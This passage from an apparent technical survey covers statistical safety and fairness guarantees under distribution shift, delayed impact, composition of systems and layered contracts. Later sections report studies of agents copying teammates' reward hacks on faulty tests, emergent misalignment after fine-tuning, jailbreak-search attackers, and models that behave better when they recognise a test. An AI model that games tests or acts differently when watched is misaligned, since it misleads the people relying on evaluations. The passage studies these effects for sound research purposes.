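Human graders may also approve a long technical answer with a subtle flaw, and a model that has learned to satisfy them may produce more such answers. Prediction-powered inference uses human labels to correct the judge, so it can't correct errors in the labels. The safety test still needs a margin for those errors.

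## When deployment differs from the test data

Even with a perfect measure of harm, the result of a safety test applies only to the population the test cases came from. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 5 per cent of cases from group A and 15 per cent from group B. If 80 per cent of the test cases come from group A, the overall error rate is 7 per cent, and with enough data the model passes a limit of 8 per cent. If 60 per cent of the cases in deployment then come from group B, the error rate rises to 11 per cent, although the model's accuracy on each group has not changed.

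### Reweighting the test data

*Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduced Shifty, a family of Seldonian algorithms for this situation. Shifty allows the groups' shares of the population to change but assumes that nothing changes within each group. If group B triples in size, its new members must resemble the old ones in features and outcomes. The user needs no data from the new population but has to state the new shares, or a range for them.

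When the user knows the new shares, the safety test works as follows.

1. Give each group a weight, its share in use divided by its share in the test data. Group A's weight is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and group B's is 0.6/0.2 = 3.
2. Multiply the error on each test case by its group's weight. The average is now 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.15 × 3 = 0.11, the true error rate in use.
3. Calculate the upper confidence bound from the weighted errors, and return the model only if the bound is within the limit.

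Some constraints concern only part of the population, such as women. The weights then use each group's share of the women:

weight for group t = (t's share of the women in use) / (t's share of the women in the test data)

The algorithm can work out the new share because it assumes that the proportion of women within each group stays the same. If women make up half of group A and a quarter of group B, the weights in the example become about 0.64 and 3.86.

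Reweighting loosens the bound. With 2,000 test cases and δ at 5 per cent, the t-test's bound on the original error rate is about 7.9 per cent, so the model just passes. After weighting, each mistake in group B counts as 3, and the standard deviation doubles from about 0.26 to 0.52. The margin grows from 0.9 to 1.9 points, and the bound rises to 12.9 per cent. Getting the old margin back would take about four times as much data. With Hoeffding's inequality it would take nine times as much, because that margin depends on the range of scores, which has tripled. Giguere (2021), in *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, tested an early version of the method that used Hoeffding's inequality, and it never returned a model.

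If the user gives a range of shares, the algorithm uses the highest bound for any mix in that range. It doesn't have to divide δ among the mixes, because only one mix is the true one and the highest bound is at least as high as the bound for that mix. The algorithm finds the maximum by numerical search, so the guarantee also depends on the search working.

Allowing for a wider range of mixes requires more test data. In the example, if group B could make up as much as 25 per cent of cases, the worst error rate is 7.5 per cent. A sample that matched the true rates would then need about 8,300 cases to pass, compared with about 1,800 for the original mix. If group B's share exceeds 30 per cent, the model's true error rate is above the limit.

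### Results on census and student records

The main experiment in *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* used US census records from 1994 to predict who earned more than $50,000. The constraints compared black and white people, and the shift reduced one sex's share of the population from 32.4 to 15 per cent. The researchers drew 25 training sets of each size. Ordinary Seldonian algorithms met the constraints on the original population but often broke them after the shift. Shifty's failure rate stayed below 5 per cent at every training-set size. It also stayed below 5 per cent in a harder version, where the researchers gave the algorithm only a range for that sex's share, 16.2 to 66.1 per cent, and then chose the worst mix for each model.

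Twenty-five trials are too few to show that the failure rate is at most 5 per cent at any one size, since even with no failures the upper bound would be about 11 per cent. The researchers created the shift by resampling one dataset, which made Shifty's assumption exactly true. The experiment therefore tests the statistics but not whether real populations change in this way.

A competing method, RFLearn, broke the limit on selection rates in every trial, but it exceeded the tolerance of 5 percentage points by an average of only 1.75 points. A failure rate counts small and large violations equally.

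The second experiment reused the Brazilian student records from the grades experiments. The constraints compared men and women while the racial mix changed, with one racial group growing from 0.6 to 30 per cent of students. Each record from that group then counts about 50 times, so if 5,000 records go to the safety test, about 30 students determine nearly a third of the result. Shifty again kept its failure rate within 5 per cent, but it tended to return NSF for three of the five definitions of fairness. Giguere and colleagues attribute this to strict constraints, though the large weights probably contributed.

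They also report that Shifty loses little or no accuracy when it has enough data. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the experiments and confirmed the fairness results but could not confirm the claim about accuracy. In Giguere's earlier tests on the student records, requiring fairness under a shift usually lowered the best achievable accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and the algorithms fell well short of even that lower accuracy. In one test, the most accurate model that was fair on the original population met the fairness limit with 0.0126 to spare, while the most accurate one that stayed fair under the shift had only 0.0021 to spare. Confirming a margin one-sixth as wide takes about 36 times as much data.

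### What stays fixed

Whether a model that is fair by a given measure stays fair after a shift depends on what the shift leaves unchanged. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris et al., 2022) gives conditions for several measures. The table lists these, along with the case that Shifty covers.

| What changes | What stays fixed | What carries over | Example |
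|---|---|---|---|
| Group shares | Everything within each group | Each group's own rates | A clinic's patients become older on average |
| The mix of inputs | The outcomes for any given input | The error rate on each kind of input | A bank attracts people with short credit histories |
| Base rates within groups | The features of people with a given outcome | Each group's false positive and false negative rates | A disease spreads faster in one group |
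| Outcomes for the same inputs | The inputs in each group | Each group's selection rate | A recession makes the same borrowers default more often |
| Several of these at once | Possibly nothing | Possibly nothing | A hospital adopts a model from another country |

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) analyses the case where base rates change. Suppose that in each of two groups, 30 per cent of people are ill, and a medical test catches 70 per cent of ill people and wrongly flags 30 per cent of healthy people. The test flags 42 per cent of each group, and half of those flagged are ill. Then the illness rate in one group rises to 50 per cent. If the measurements the test uses are distributed as before among ill people and among healthy people, it still catches 70 per cent of the ill and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the healthy. But it now flags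 50 per cent of that group, and 70 per cent of those flagged are ill. The two groups still have equal error rates, but their selection rates differ by 8 percentage points and their predictive values by 20.

The selection rate changes by the change in the base rate multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates, here 20 × 0.4 = 8 points. The selection rate of a more accurate test therefore changes more. With true and false positive rates of 90 and 10 per cent, the gap would be 16 points. Asiaee and Aryan prove that an informative classifier can have equal selection rates both before and after such a shift only if both groups' selection rates change by the same amount. When the groups have the same error rates, both base rates must change by the same number of points.

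Because the error rates are fixed, the hospital can also fix the problem without new diagnoses. If the test flags 50 per cent of a group, the group's illness rate must be (0.50 − 0.30)/(0.70 − 0.30) = 50 per cent. The hospital can then adjust each group's threshold until the selection rates match. If the test flags more people for a reason other than a rise in illness, such as a new laboratory machine, this calculation gives the wrong illness rate.

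In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) instead define a model as fair if its predictions stay stable when the groups' shares of the population change. In their example, a model selects 80 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other. As the second group grows from none of the population to all of it, the overall selection rate falls from 80 to 40 per cent. This largest possible change, 40 percentage points, equals the gap between the groups' selection rates, so limiting the gap also limits how far any change in the groups' shares can move the overall rate.

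The same arithmetic applies to the opening example, where the error rates of groups A and B differ by 10 points. Group B's share rose by 40 points, so the overall error rate rose by 4 points. If the user had limited the gap to 2 points, no change in the mix of the two groups could have raised the overall error rate by more than 2 points, and the user would not have needed to predict the mix. This limit covers only changes in the shares of the named groups, and it relies on the same assumption as Shifty.

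### Fairness that did not transfer

Real changes often break that assumption. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict income from US census data and adjusted them to select white and Black people equally often. On national data, this reduced the gap in selection rates from 17.7 percentage points to 0.3. But a model with equal selection rates in one state could have a clear gap in another, and the direction of the change was unpredictable. Time mattered much less, as a national model adjusted on 2014 data kept nearly the same gap through 2018, although its accuracy fell slightly. A guarantee may therefore last for years where the developer tested the model but fail as soon as the model is used in another state, though four years is a short period.

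Schrouff and colleagues found larger failures in medicine. They trained a model to recognise skin conditions on 12,024 cases from two US states. Its accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on other cases from the same source, but by up to 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The Colombian patients were older, some conditions were more or less common even among patients of the same age and sex, and the images differed. Reweighting by age would have corrected only part of these differences.

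Their other model predicted which intensive care patients would stay more than three days. The researchers trained it on general units and tested it on cardiac units. They first adjusted it to equalize error rates across age groups, which reduced the accuracy gap in the general units from about 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment increased the accuracy gap to 11.4 points and the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.16. Before the adjustment, the model had performed relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively well for them in the cardiac units, so a correction that helped them in the general units could worsen the imbalance in the cardiac units.

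Schrouff and colleagues also propose a way to identify what has changed. For each variable, such as diagnosis, an analyst reweights the two datasets so that the variable's known causes, such as age and sex, match. If the diagnoses still differ, something else about the new setting affects them. The method found shifts the researchers had planted, but it needs labelled cases from the new setting and can miss a change when those cases are few. The researchers recommend using it to find problems, not to certify that a variable has stayed the same.

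### Requests the system was not built for

In 2026, Priye and colleagues tested several repairs on a system that sorts requests to an assistant into known types. At least 90 per cent of the requests that its gate lets through should be sorted correctly. Out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the types, made up 6.25 per cent of the usual data but 18.18 per cent of the benchmark's official test set, so even a published benchmark can contain a shift.

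When the researchers raised the out-of-scope share to 30 per cent, only 75.3 per cent of the requests that the old gate let through were correct. Exact reweighting, which counts each out-of-scope calibration case about 4.8 times if the original share is 6.25 per cent, raised this to 93.5 per cent, but the new gate let through only 45.5 per cent of requests. When the researchers had to estimate the weights from the new requests, the gate let through 68.7 per cent, but only 86.7 per cent of those were correct, which is below the target. Errors in the weights can therefore undo the guarantee.

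In another experiment, the researchers kept the requests the same but changed some of the right answers, so that a fraction of the system's confident, correct answers became errors. Reweighting can't correct for this change because it compares old and new inputs, which are identical here. With 5 per cent of those answers changed, recalibrating on new labels restored accuracy to 91.3 per cent but cut the share of requests let through to 51.7 per cent. With 10 per cent changed, no gate passed the test in any repetition.

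A company can recalibrate only once it knows something has changed. The researchers' monitor labelled 5 per cent of traffic and looked for problems at 40 checkpoints. When 2.5 per cent of the confident answers had become wrong, it raised the alarm within 2,000 probes only 11.3 per cent of the time. The monitor has to divide its permitted false alarm rate among its checks, much as a team divides δ among repeated safety tests. Each check therefore needs strong evidence, and the system keeps serving wrong answers while that evidence accumulates.

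### Changing prompts

HC-RLHF's theorem assumes that people will send the same mix of prompts after release as in the data. Shifty's weights could relax this assumption if developers could name the variable that changes. If Portuguese prompts rise from 2 to 10 per cent, the safety test could give each Portuguese answer five times its original weight. In the earlier experiment with school science questions, separate thresholds for each difficulty level kept the model within its error limit when the mix of questions changed, which supports this approach in a simple case.

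That works for language only if Portuguese speakers keep asking the same things. A sudden rise in their share usually has a cause, such as a contract with Brazilian schools, which would also bring younger users and more homework questions. Developers could add topic and age to the list, but each variable multiplies the number of groups, and they would have to state a range of shares for every group. New uses are a bigger problem. If nobody used the model to control a web browser during testing, the test data contains no such cases to reweight.

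The right answer can also change while the prompts stay the same, and only new labels can reveal this. After a drug recall, for example, people may ask the same question about the drug, but the old answer is now dangerous.

A short list of variables may be enough to describe how prompts change for a narrow product, such as a bank's assistant with a fixed set of tasks, but it is unlikely to be enough for a public chatbot.

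Giguere offers a guarantee that doesn't need such a list. The user limits the total size of the shift, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, take each possible case, multiply its new probability by the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and add up the results. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. For a harm that either occurs or doesn't, with a rate of p in the test population, the highest possible rate q in use is the solution of

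q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = ε

where ε is now the largest divergence the user allows. In practice p also has to be an upper bound from a sample. In experiments on the student records, models from this method stayed within their fairness limits under such shifts, while models from ordinary Seldonian algorithms often did not. The method was less accurate and needed more data.

A guarantee this general can be very loose. Changing the mix of groups A and B from 80/20 to 40/60 is a divergence of about 0.38. If the user knows only that figure, the guarantee has to allow for the error rate rising from 7 per cent to about 37 per cent, although the actual rate after the change is 11 per cent. Even small shifts matter when harm is rare. If one topic grows from 1 to 5 per cent of prompts and nothing else changes, the divergence is only about 0.04. But if the model always gives harmful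 answers on that topic and never on others, the harm rate also rises from 1 to 5 per cent.

The user also has to choose ε, which is hard to measure for prompts because most long prompts occur only once. Counting topics underestimates ε because it misses changes within each topic.

A more practical option is to keep testing the model on random samples of recent prompts. Each test covers the period it sampled, so the developer has to assume only that little has changed since. As with retries, the repeated tests have to share one error budget. Prompts would drift anyway, but the model's answers can also change what people ask, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

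### Users who look for failures

Some users deliberately choose prompts that make the model fail. Suppose a model fails on one prompt in a million. If an attacker finds those prompts and sends nothing else, the failure rate for that attacker is 100 per cent. The divergence from ordinary use is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, and a guarantee that allows for a shift of that size cannot rule out any failure rate. If the attacker invents a kind of prompt that had no chance of appearing in the test, the divergence is infinite.

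Reweighting doesn't solve this either. A developer could treat attackers as a group and state a range for their share of traffic. But Shifty requires the prompts within each group to stay the same, and attackers change theirs when an attack stops working. The earlier jailbreak tests of Safe RLHF's model showed that training does not reliably stop attackers.

A developer can still get a valid bound by assuming that every attack succeeds. If ordinary prompts lead to harm at a rate of at most p and attackers send at most a share s of all prompts, the overall rate of harm is at most

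(1 − s) × p + s

With p at 0.1 per cent and s at 1 per cent, that is about 1.1 per cent, whatever the attackers send. This may be acceptable for insults or bad jokes, but it is useless for instructions that could help someone make a weapon, where one successful attack may be enough. The developer also has to know s, which is difficult when attackers disguise their prompts as ordinary ones.

For serious harms, a tester can certify the model against a particular attack method instead of a population of prompts. The tester fixes the method and its budget, such as an automated search that may try 1,000 prompts per forbidden request, then runs the whole search on a random sample of requests. If 299 independent searches all fail, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that this method succeeds on at most 1 per cent of such requests. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker with a larger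 budget or a new method.

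## Effects of deployment and combinations of systems

The shifts in the previous section came from outside the model, but a model's decisions can also change the people it is used on. A borrower who defaults gets a lower credit score, so a bank's decisions this year affect who can borrow next year. A limit on approval rates doesn't account for this, so a bank can meet the limit and still leave the people it is meant to protect worse off.

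### Loans that lower credit scores

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) modelled this effect. In its simulations, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. On average, a loan therefore raises the scores of people with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying and lowers the scores of those with less. Banks tend to be stricter because they lose more on a default than they earn on a repaid loan. If a bank loses four times as much, it profits on average only from lending to people with more than an 80 per cent chance of repaying.

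Suppose such a bank serves two groups. In the smaller group, 20 per cent of people have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, 30 per cent have a 50 per cent chance, and the rest have a lower chance. In the larger group, half have a 90 per cent chance and the rest are bad risks. With no fairness rule, the bank lends to 20 per cent of the smaller group and 50 per cent of the larger one. Each loan in the smaller group raises the borrower's score by an average of 0.9 × 75 − 0.1 × 150 = 52.5 points, so the group's average score rises by 10.5 points.

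Suppose the bank has to lend to both groups at the same rate, and it chooses a rate of 50 per cent. The extra loans in the smaller group go to people with a 50 per cent chance of repaying, whose scores fall by an average of 37.5 points. The group's average score now falls by 0.75 points, although the bank meets the fairness limit exactly.

The bank could also meet the limit by lending to just 20 per cent of the larger group. But if that group is more than three times the size of the smaller one, the lost profit would exceed the cost of the bad loans. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, equal selection rates harm a disadvantaged group if it makes up a small enough share of the population.

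They also ran the model on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, equal selection rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers, but equal opportunity did not. When the bank lost ten times as much, neither policy lowered it. The scores and default rates were real, but the researchers chose how much the scores would change.

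In other settings, equal opportunity is the rule that causes harm, and it can even lead a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule. Fairness rules are more likely to help if the bank underestimates how many people in the group would repay. The model also treats a refusal as harmless, which makes extra lending look worse by comparison.

### How ELF tests later outcomes

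Liu and colleagues needed a formula for how each decision changes a score. ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), the Seldonian algorithm that Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, instead uses records of what happened to people after earlier decisions. Each record includes the old model's prediction and the delayed impact, a later measurement such as the person's savings rate two years on. The constraint for a group is

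g = τ − the group's average delayed impact under the new model

Higher values of delayed impact are better. If the user sets τ to the average delayed impact under the old model, g is positive when the new model leaves the group worse off.

The records show only what happened under the old model. To estimate what would happen under the new one, ELF reweights the recorded outcomes, as RobinHood does:

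weight = (new model's probability of making the recorded prediction) / (old model's probability of making it)

Suppose the old model approved half of a certain kind of applicant at random. Those it approved later saved 10 per cent of their income on average, and the others saved 4 per cent. If the new model would approve 80 per cent, each approval gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each refusal gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The estimated savings rate is

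0.5 × 1.6 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 4 = 8.8 per cent

compared with 7 per cent under the old model. The safety test then uses the weighted outcomes.

Weber and colleagues prove the standard Seldonian guarantee for ELF. They also adapt the proof that RobinHood, under certain assumptions, becomes almost certain to return a model as the data grow. Besides the usual conditions for a safety test, the guarantee needs three more:

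- The old model had some chance of making every prediction that the new one might make. If a bank always refused people with no credit history, its records can't show how a loan would have affected them.
- A prediction has the same effect on the same kind of person whichever model makes it. This could fail if a bank lends so widely that house prices rise and each loan buys less.
- The effects of decisions have not changed since the old model made them. With a two-year outcome, the data are at least two years old.

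The first condition is harder to meet than it seems. Weber and colleagues note that many classifiers give every label a non-zero probability, but this helps only if the organisation draws its decisions at random from those probabilities. A bank that always acts on the more likely label, for example, would not meet the condition. Very small probabilities are also a problem. If the old model approved someone with a 1 per cent probability and the new one would do so with an 80 per cent probability, that record counts 80 times, which makes the bound much looser.

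In the experiments, a classifier used records of young people in US foster care to predict who would have a full-time job after leaving care. The constraints required that neither Black nor White youths be worse off than under the existing model, with δ at 10 per cent for each group. In 500 trials, ELF never returned a model that broke either constraint. The other methods, including Seldonian algorithms with ordinary fairness constraints, always broke the constraint for Black youths. ELF needed at least 1,000 records to return a model, and with 4,096 it returned one 91 per cent of the time. At 1,000 records its accuracy was 83 per cent, compared with more than 90 per cent for the others, but the gap shrank with more data.

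However, the researchers simulated the delayed impact. In the main experiment it was 0.9 times the prediction (1 for a job, 0 for no job) plus a small random amount unrelated to the prediction, so a group is worse off exactly when the new model predicts a job less often than the old one did. The other methods did not have the constraint that no group be worse off, so it is unsurprising that they violated it. The experiment supports ELF's statistics but doesn't show how well ELF would work with a real later outcome.

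Logs often lack real outcomes, particularly for language models. A chatbot's logs contain its answers but rarely what users did next. Importance weights are also impractical for long answers. If a new model makes each of an answer's 500 tokens 2 per cent more likely, that answer's record gets a weight of about 20,000.

### When a person makes the final decision

A guarantee about a model's output may not hold for the decisions people make with it. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* using prediction sets, lists of possible answers that get longer when a model is less certain. Many researchers had treated equal coverage as the standard for fairness, meaning that the lists should contain the right answer equally often for each group.

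Each of the 600 participants did one of three tasks. Some got no help, some got lists with 90 per cent coverage overall, and some got lists with 90 per cent coverage in every group. For each group of people shown or described in the tasks, the researchers calculated how much the lists improved participants' odds of answering correctly. The table gives the largest improvement divided by the smallest, so 1 means the lists improved the odds equally for every group.

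| Task | Groups | 90% coverage overall | 90% coverage in every group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify an occupation from a photo | Age | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Identify an occupation from a biography | Gender | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Identify an emotion from a voice | Gender | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Equal coverage increased the disparity in all three tasks, probably because a model needs longer lists to reach the same coverage for a group that is harder to classify, and people choose less accurately from long lists. In the photo task, equalising coverage cut the largest coverage gap between age groups from 11.4 percentage points to 2.6, but increased the largest gap in average list length from 0.75 occupations to 3.16. For photos of older people, participants' odds of being right were 9 per cent lower than with no help, although that drop could be due to chance.

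The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The researchers did not test whether the increases in disparity were statistically significant, and if the two kinds of list were equally fair, equal coverage would still do worse in all three tasks by chance about one time in eight. However, they predicted the result in advance, and the disparities closely followed the differences in list length. They recommend making lists equally long for each group. But list length is also a proxy, so a user who can observe people's final decisions should define g in terms of those decisions.

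### Fair parts and an unfair whole

Combining automated systems causes similar problems. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives an example that applies to two colleges with the same admissions rule. Everyone in group B has a 75 per cent chance of admission. Half of group A is certain to get in, and everyone in the other half has a 50 per cent chance. Each college therefore admits 75 per cent of each group.

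If everyone applies to both colleges and the decisions are independent, the share of group B that gets at least one place is 1 − 0.25² = 93.75 per cent. In group A, the stronger half always gets in and the weaker half now has a 75 per cent chance, so the share is 87.5 per cent. The combined gap is 6.25 percentage points, which would break a 5-point limit even though each college has a gap of zero on its own.

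Whether this is unfair depends on the measure. Dwork and Ilvento point out that the second application narrows the gap between individuals' chances, since the lowest chance rises from 50 to 75 per cent while the highest stays at 100. With five colleges, the gap between the groups falls to about 1.5 percentage points.

Their advertising example is more troubling. Suppose an employer bids to show a job advert to 60 per cent of qualified men and the same share of qualified women. A household-goods company targets likely buyers and outbids the employer for half of the women and 10 per cent of the men. If the two companies choose their targets independently, 54 per cent of the men see the job advert but only 30 per cent of the women do. The employer's rule treats men and women equally, so an audit of that rule alone would not reveal the disparity.

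Correcting the averages may not solve the problem. If the women the company targets are all new mothers, the employer could bid for every other woman and slightly fewer men to reach half of each sex, but no new mother would see the advert. The employer might not detect this, because it may not be legally allowed to collect data on who is a parent.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that such failures are possible for almost any two competing tasks, no matter how the platform breaks ties. They also propose a fix in which the platform first picks an advertiser at random, then applies only that advertiser's rule. With even odds, 30 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women would see the job advert. The drawback is that both advertisers reach fewer people.

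Anthis and colleagues apply the argument to language models that pass their output to other models. For example, ChatGPT can write the description that DALL-E, an image generator, turns into a picture. Separate fairness guarantees for the two models would not cover the picture. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate images of soldiers and political figures in 2024, outsiders found it hard to work out how the text had led to the images. Anthis and colleagues also suggest that combining models could help if one corrected another's output, but the correcting model might have blind spots too.

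A guarantee for the whole system is still possible in these examples, because a tester can treat the two models as one and apply the safety test to the final pictures. But the result covers only the pair of versions tested, and ten versions of each model make 100 pairs.

### Agents that learn from each other's cheating

An agent changes the files and accounts it works on, so its next task may start from whatever it left behind. It may also read the work of other agents, or email people who then act differently. A test that starts every task from a clean folder doesn't capture any of these effects.

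In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments to measure how other agents' work affects whether an agent cheats. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would always fail it. They had instructions not to write code to fit particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. When agents running gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, the agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

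The accepted cheats don't explain the whole rise from 7 to 94 per cent. The team instructions also stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when given that sentence. An experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record gives a better comparison. Going from none to one raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

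Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer approved one of the 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better, if they came early enough. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, and 82 per cent did if it was marked as accepted.

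The habit also carried over to new problems, but mostly within one conversation. When agents were given a second problem and an empty record, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Clearing an agent's context between tasks may therefore remove much of the effect.

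All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary use. But they do show how misleading it can be to test agents alone. If the limit were 10 per cent and the test had enough data, gpt-5.6-luna would pass when tested alone, but would then break the rule almost every time it saw an accepted cheat.

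A tester has to count each team as one case, because teammates copy each other and so their results are not independent. Under the zero-failure rule, setting a 1 per cent limit on the share of 16-agent teams that contain a cheat would take 299 clean team runs, or 4,784 agents. The result would apply only to teams of that size with the same instructions and shared record.

### Changes to a model after its test

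A safety test covers one fixed model, but developers and their customers often train it further after the test. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can change behaviour well beyond those examples. Vaid cites *Emergent misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025), which reported that fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a language model misbehave broadly. *School of reward hacks* (2025) reported a similar result in models that had learned to cheat on harmless tasks. A low rate of harmful answers before fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of a low rate afterwards, even if the new training data look harmless.

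Anthis and colleagues note that critics of proposed AI laws make the related argument that developers cannot guarantee safety when other people can substantially modify their models. This is a strong objection to guaranteeing the safety of every future version, but whoever modifies a model can test the new version.

For yes-or-no decisions, it is sometimes enough to count how often the updated model's decisions differ from the tested model's, which requires no new labels. If the tested model is wrong in at most 5 per cent of cases and the updated model makes a different decision in at most 2 per cent, the updated model is wrong in at most 7 per cent. If the two limits come from samples, they have to split δ between them. The method is much less useful for written answers, because almost every answer changes in some way and someone has to judge which changes matter.

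### Contracts between layers

Retesting a whole system after every change takes a lot of work. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing an agent's safety checks into layers and giving each layer a contract. If the layer's input meets a stated assumption, its output meets a stated guarantee with a certain probability. Each layer's guarantee provides the next layer's assumption.

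In their example, a carer asks a robot to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed.

1. The user layer checks the plan against the request and the rules before the robot observes anything. It would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on.
2. The operational layer checks whether current conditions are among those the system is certified for. It blocks a visit to one room because a clinical procedure is under way there.
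3. The functional layer controls movement as it happens and stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

The system counts as safe only if all three guarantees hold. If they hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

Pr(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If three layers each have a guarantee that holds with 99 per cent probability, all three guarantees hold together with at least 97 per cent probability, even if their failures are related. The exact probability is the probability that the first guarantee holds, multiplied by the probability that the second holds when the first does, and then by the probability that the third holds when both do.

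The paper also gives a tighter lower bound, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together, but this bound is wrong. Suppose that all three layers fail together in 10 per cent of tasks and never fail separately. Each p is 0.9 and each pair fails together 10 per cent of the time, so the formula gives 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, but the system is safe only 90 per cent of the time. Adding the probabilities for only two of the three pairs gives a valid bound, which here is 0.9. The mistake matters because Bensalem and colleagues expect layers that use the same language model to fail together.

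They acknowledge that the probabilities are missing. Nobody can derive them from theory for language-model agents, and existing statistical methods do not yet cover estimates across several layers. The steps in an agent's run depend on each other, and uncertainty accumulates as the layers are combined. They would also like guarantees to weaken gradually when an assumption is slightly violated, but that requires a measure of the distance between two behaviours, which does not yet exist for language. Their contracts cover a single agent and guarantee nothing about messages from other agents, the kind of input that spread cheating in Vaid's teams.

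Testing whole tasks, each started afresh, avoids the problem of dependent steps. But then the tester can measure the safety of the whole system directly, usually with less data. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system is safe in at least 97 per cent of tasks takes 99 tasks without a failure. Getting the same result from the simple bound means showing that each of three layers is at least 99 per cent safe, using a third of δ for each, which takes 408 tests per layer without a failure.

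Dividing a system into layers saves work only if a developer can change one layer and keep the results for the others. That might be possible with a new motor controller in the functional layer. But a new language model changes the plans that reach every later layer, and Bensalem and colleagues accept that the developer would then have to re-estimate all the probabilities.

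## When the tested system can recognise the test

A fairness guarantee also assumes that the model treats a case the same way in testing and in use. Fairness researchers rarely state this assumption, because a fixed classifier always satisfies it. A loan model given an income and a credit history returns the same score whether an auditor or a customer supplied them. But the company that runs the classifier may know which cases are tests, and a language model may be able to tell too.

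### Audits through one interface

Regulators often audit a platform by sending queries to an interface the platform provides. A dishonest platform could give auditors fairer answers than it gives its users, which researchers call fairwashing. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor who sees only this interface can't detect altered answers that meet the fairness threshold, because an honest, fair platform could have given the same ones. Sending more queries doesn't solve this, since the auditor still sees only the interface's answers and not the ones users receive.

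A second source, such as the decisions that users actually see, can reveal the difference even if it doesn't match the first one perfectly. In an experiment on census data, the auditor had to infer people's gender from their names and was right 94.2 per cent of the time. About 5.8 per cent of comparisons would therefore fail to match even if the platform were honest. If the platform had altered 10 per cent of the answers, the expected share of mismatches would be

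0.10 × 0.942 + 0.90 × 0.058 ≈ 0.146

or about 19 in 127 comparisons, compared with 7 from an honest platform. In the experiment, 127 comparisons were enough to detect manipulation 70 per cent of the time. The auditor has to measure the 5.8 per cent independently, because the check is worthless if the platform can influence that figure.

Auditors can also use prior knowledge to limit how much unfairness a platform can hide. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers an auditor who holds a set of cases with known right answers, such as posts that a moderation system ought to allow. The auditor can then check whether the platform's answers are plausible as well as fair. The cases have to stay private, because the check gives no protection if the platform knows what the auditor expects.

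### Why more tests do not help

With a language model, the problem can arise even when the owner is honest, because the model may behave differently if its context contains signs of a test. This is called evaluation awareness.

Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and never mistakes real use for a test. It always behaves well when it recognises a test, and fails 5 per cent of the time otherwise. In 10,000 tests it will fail about 50 times, so the observed failure rate is about 0.5 per cent and the exact upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is about 0.63 per cent. The true rate in use is 5 per cent, about eight times the bound. Running a million tests would lower the bound to about 0.51 per cent, further from the true rate.

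The statistics are correct for the tests, but for a language model, a case includes everything in its context. If that context contains signs of a test, testing itself creates a distribution shift, because the test cases and the real ones come from different distributions even when every request is identical.

A tester who knew how good the model was at recognising tests could correct for it. If r is the share of tests it recognises and f is its failure rate in the rest, then

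failure rate in tests = (1 − r) × f

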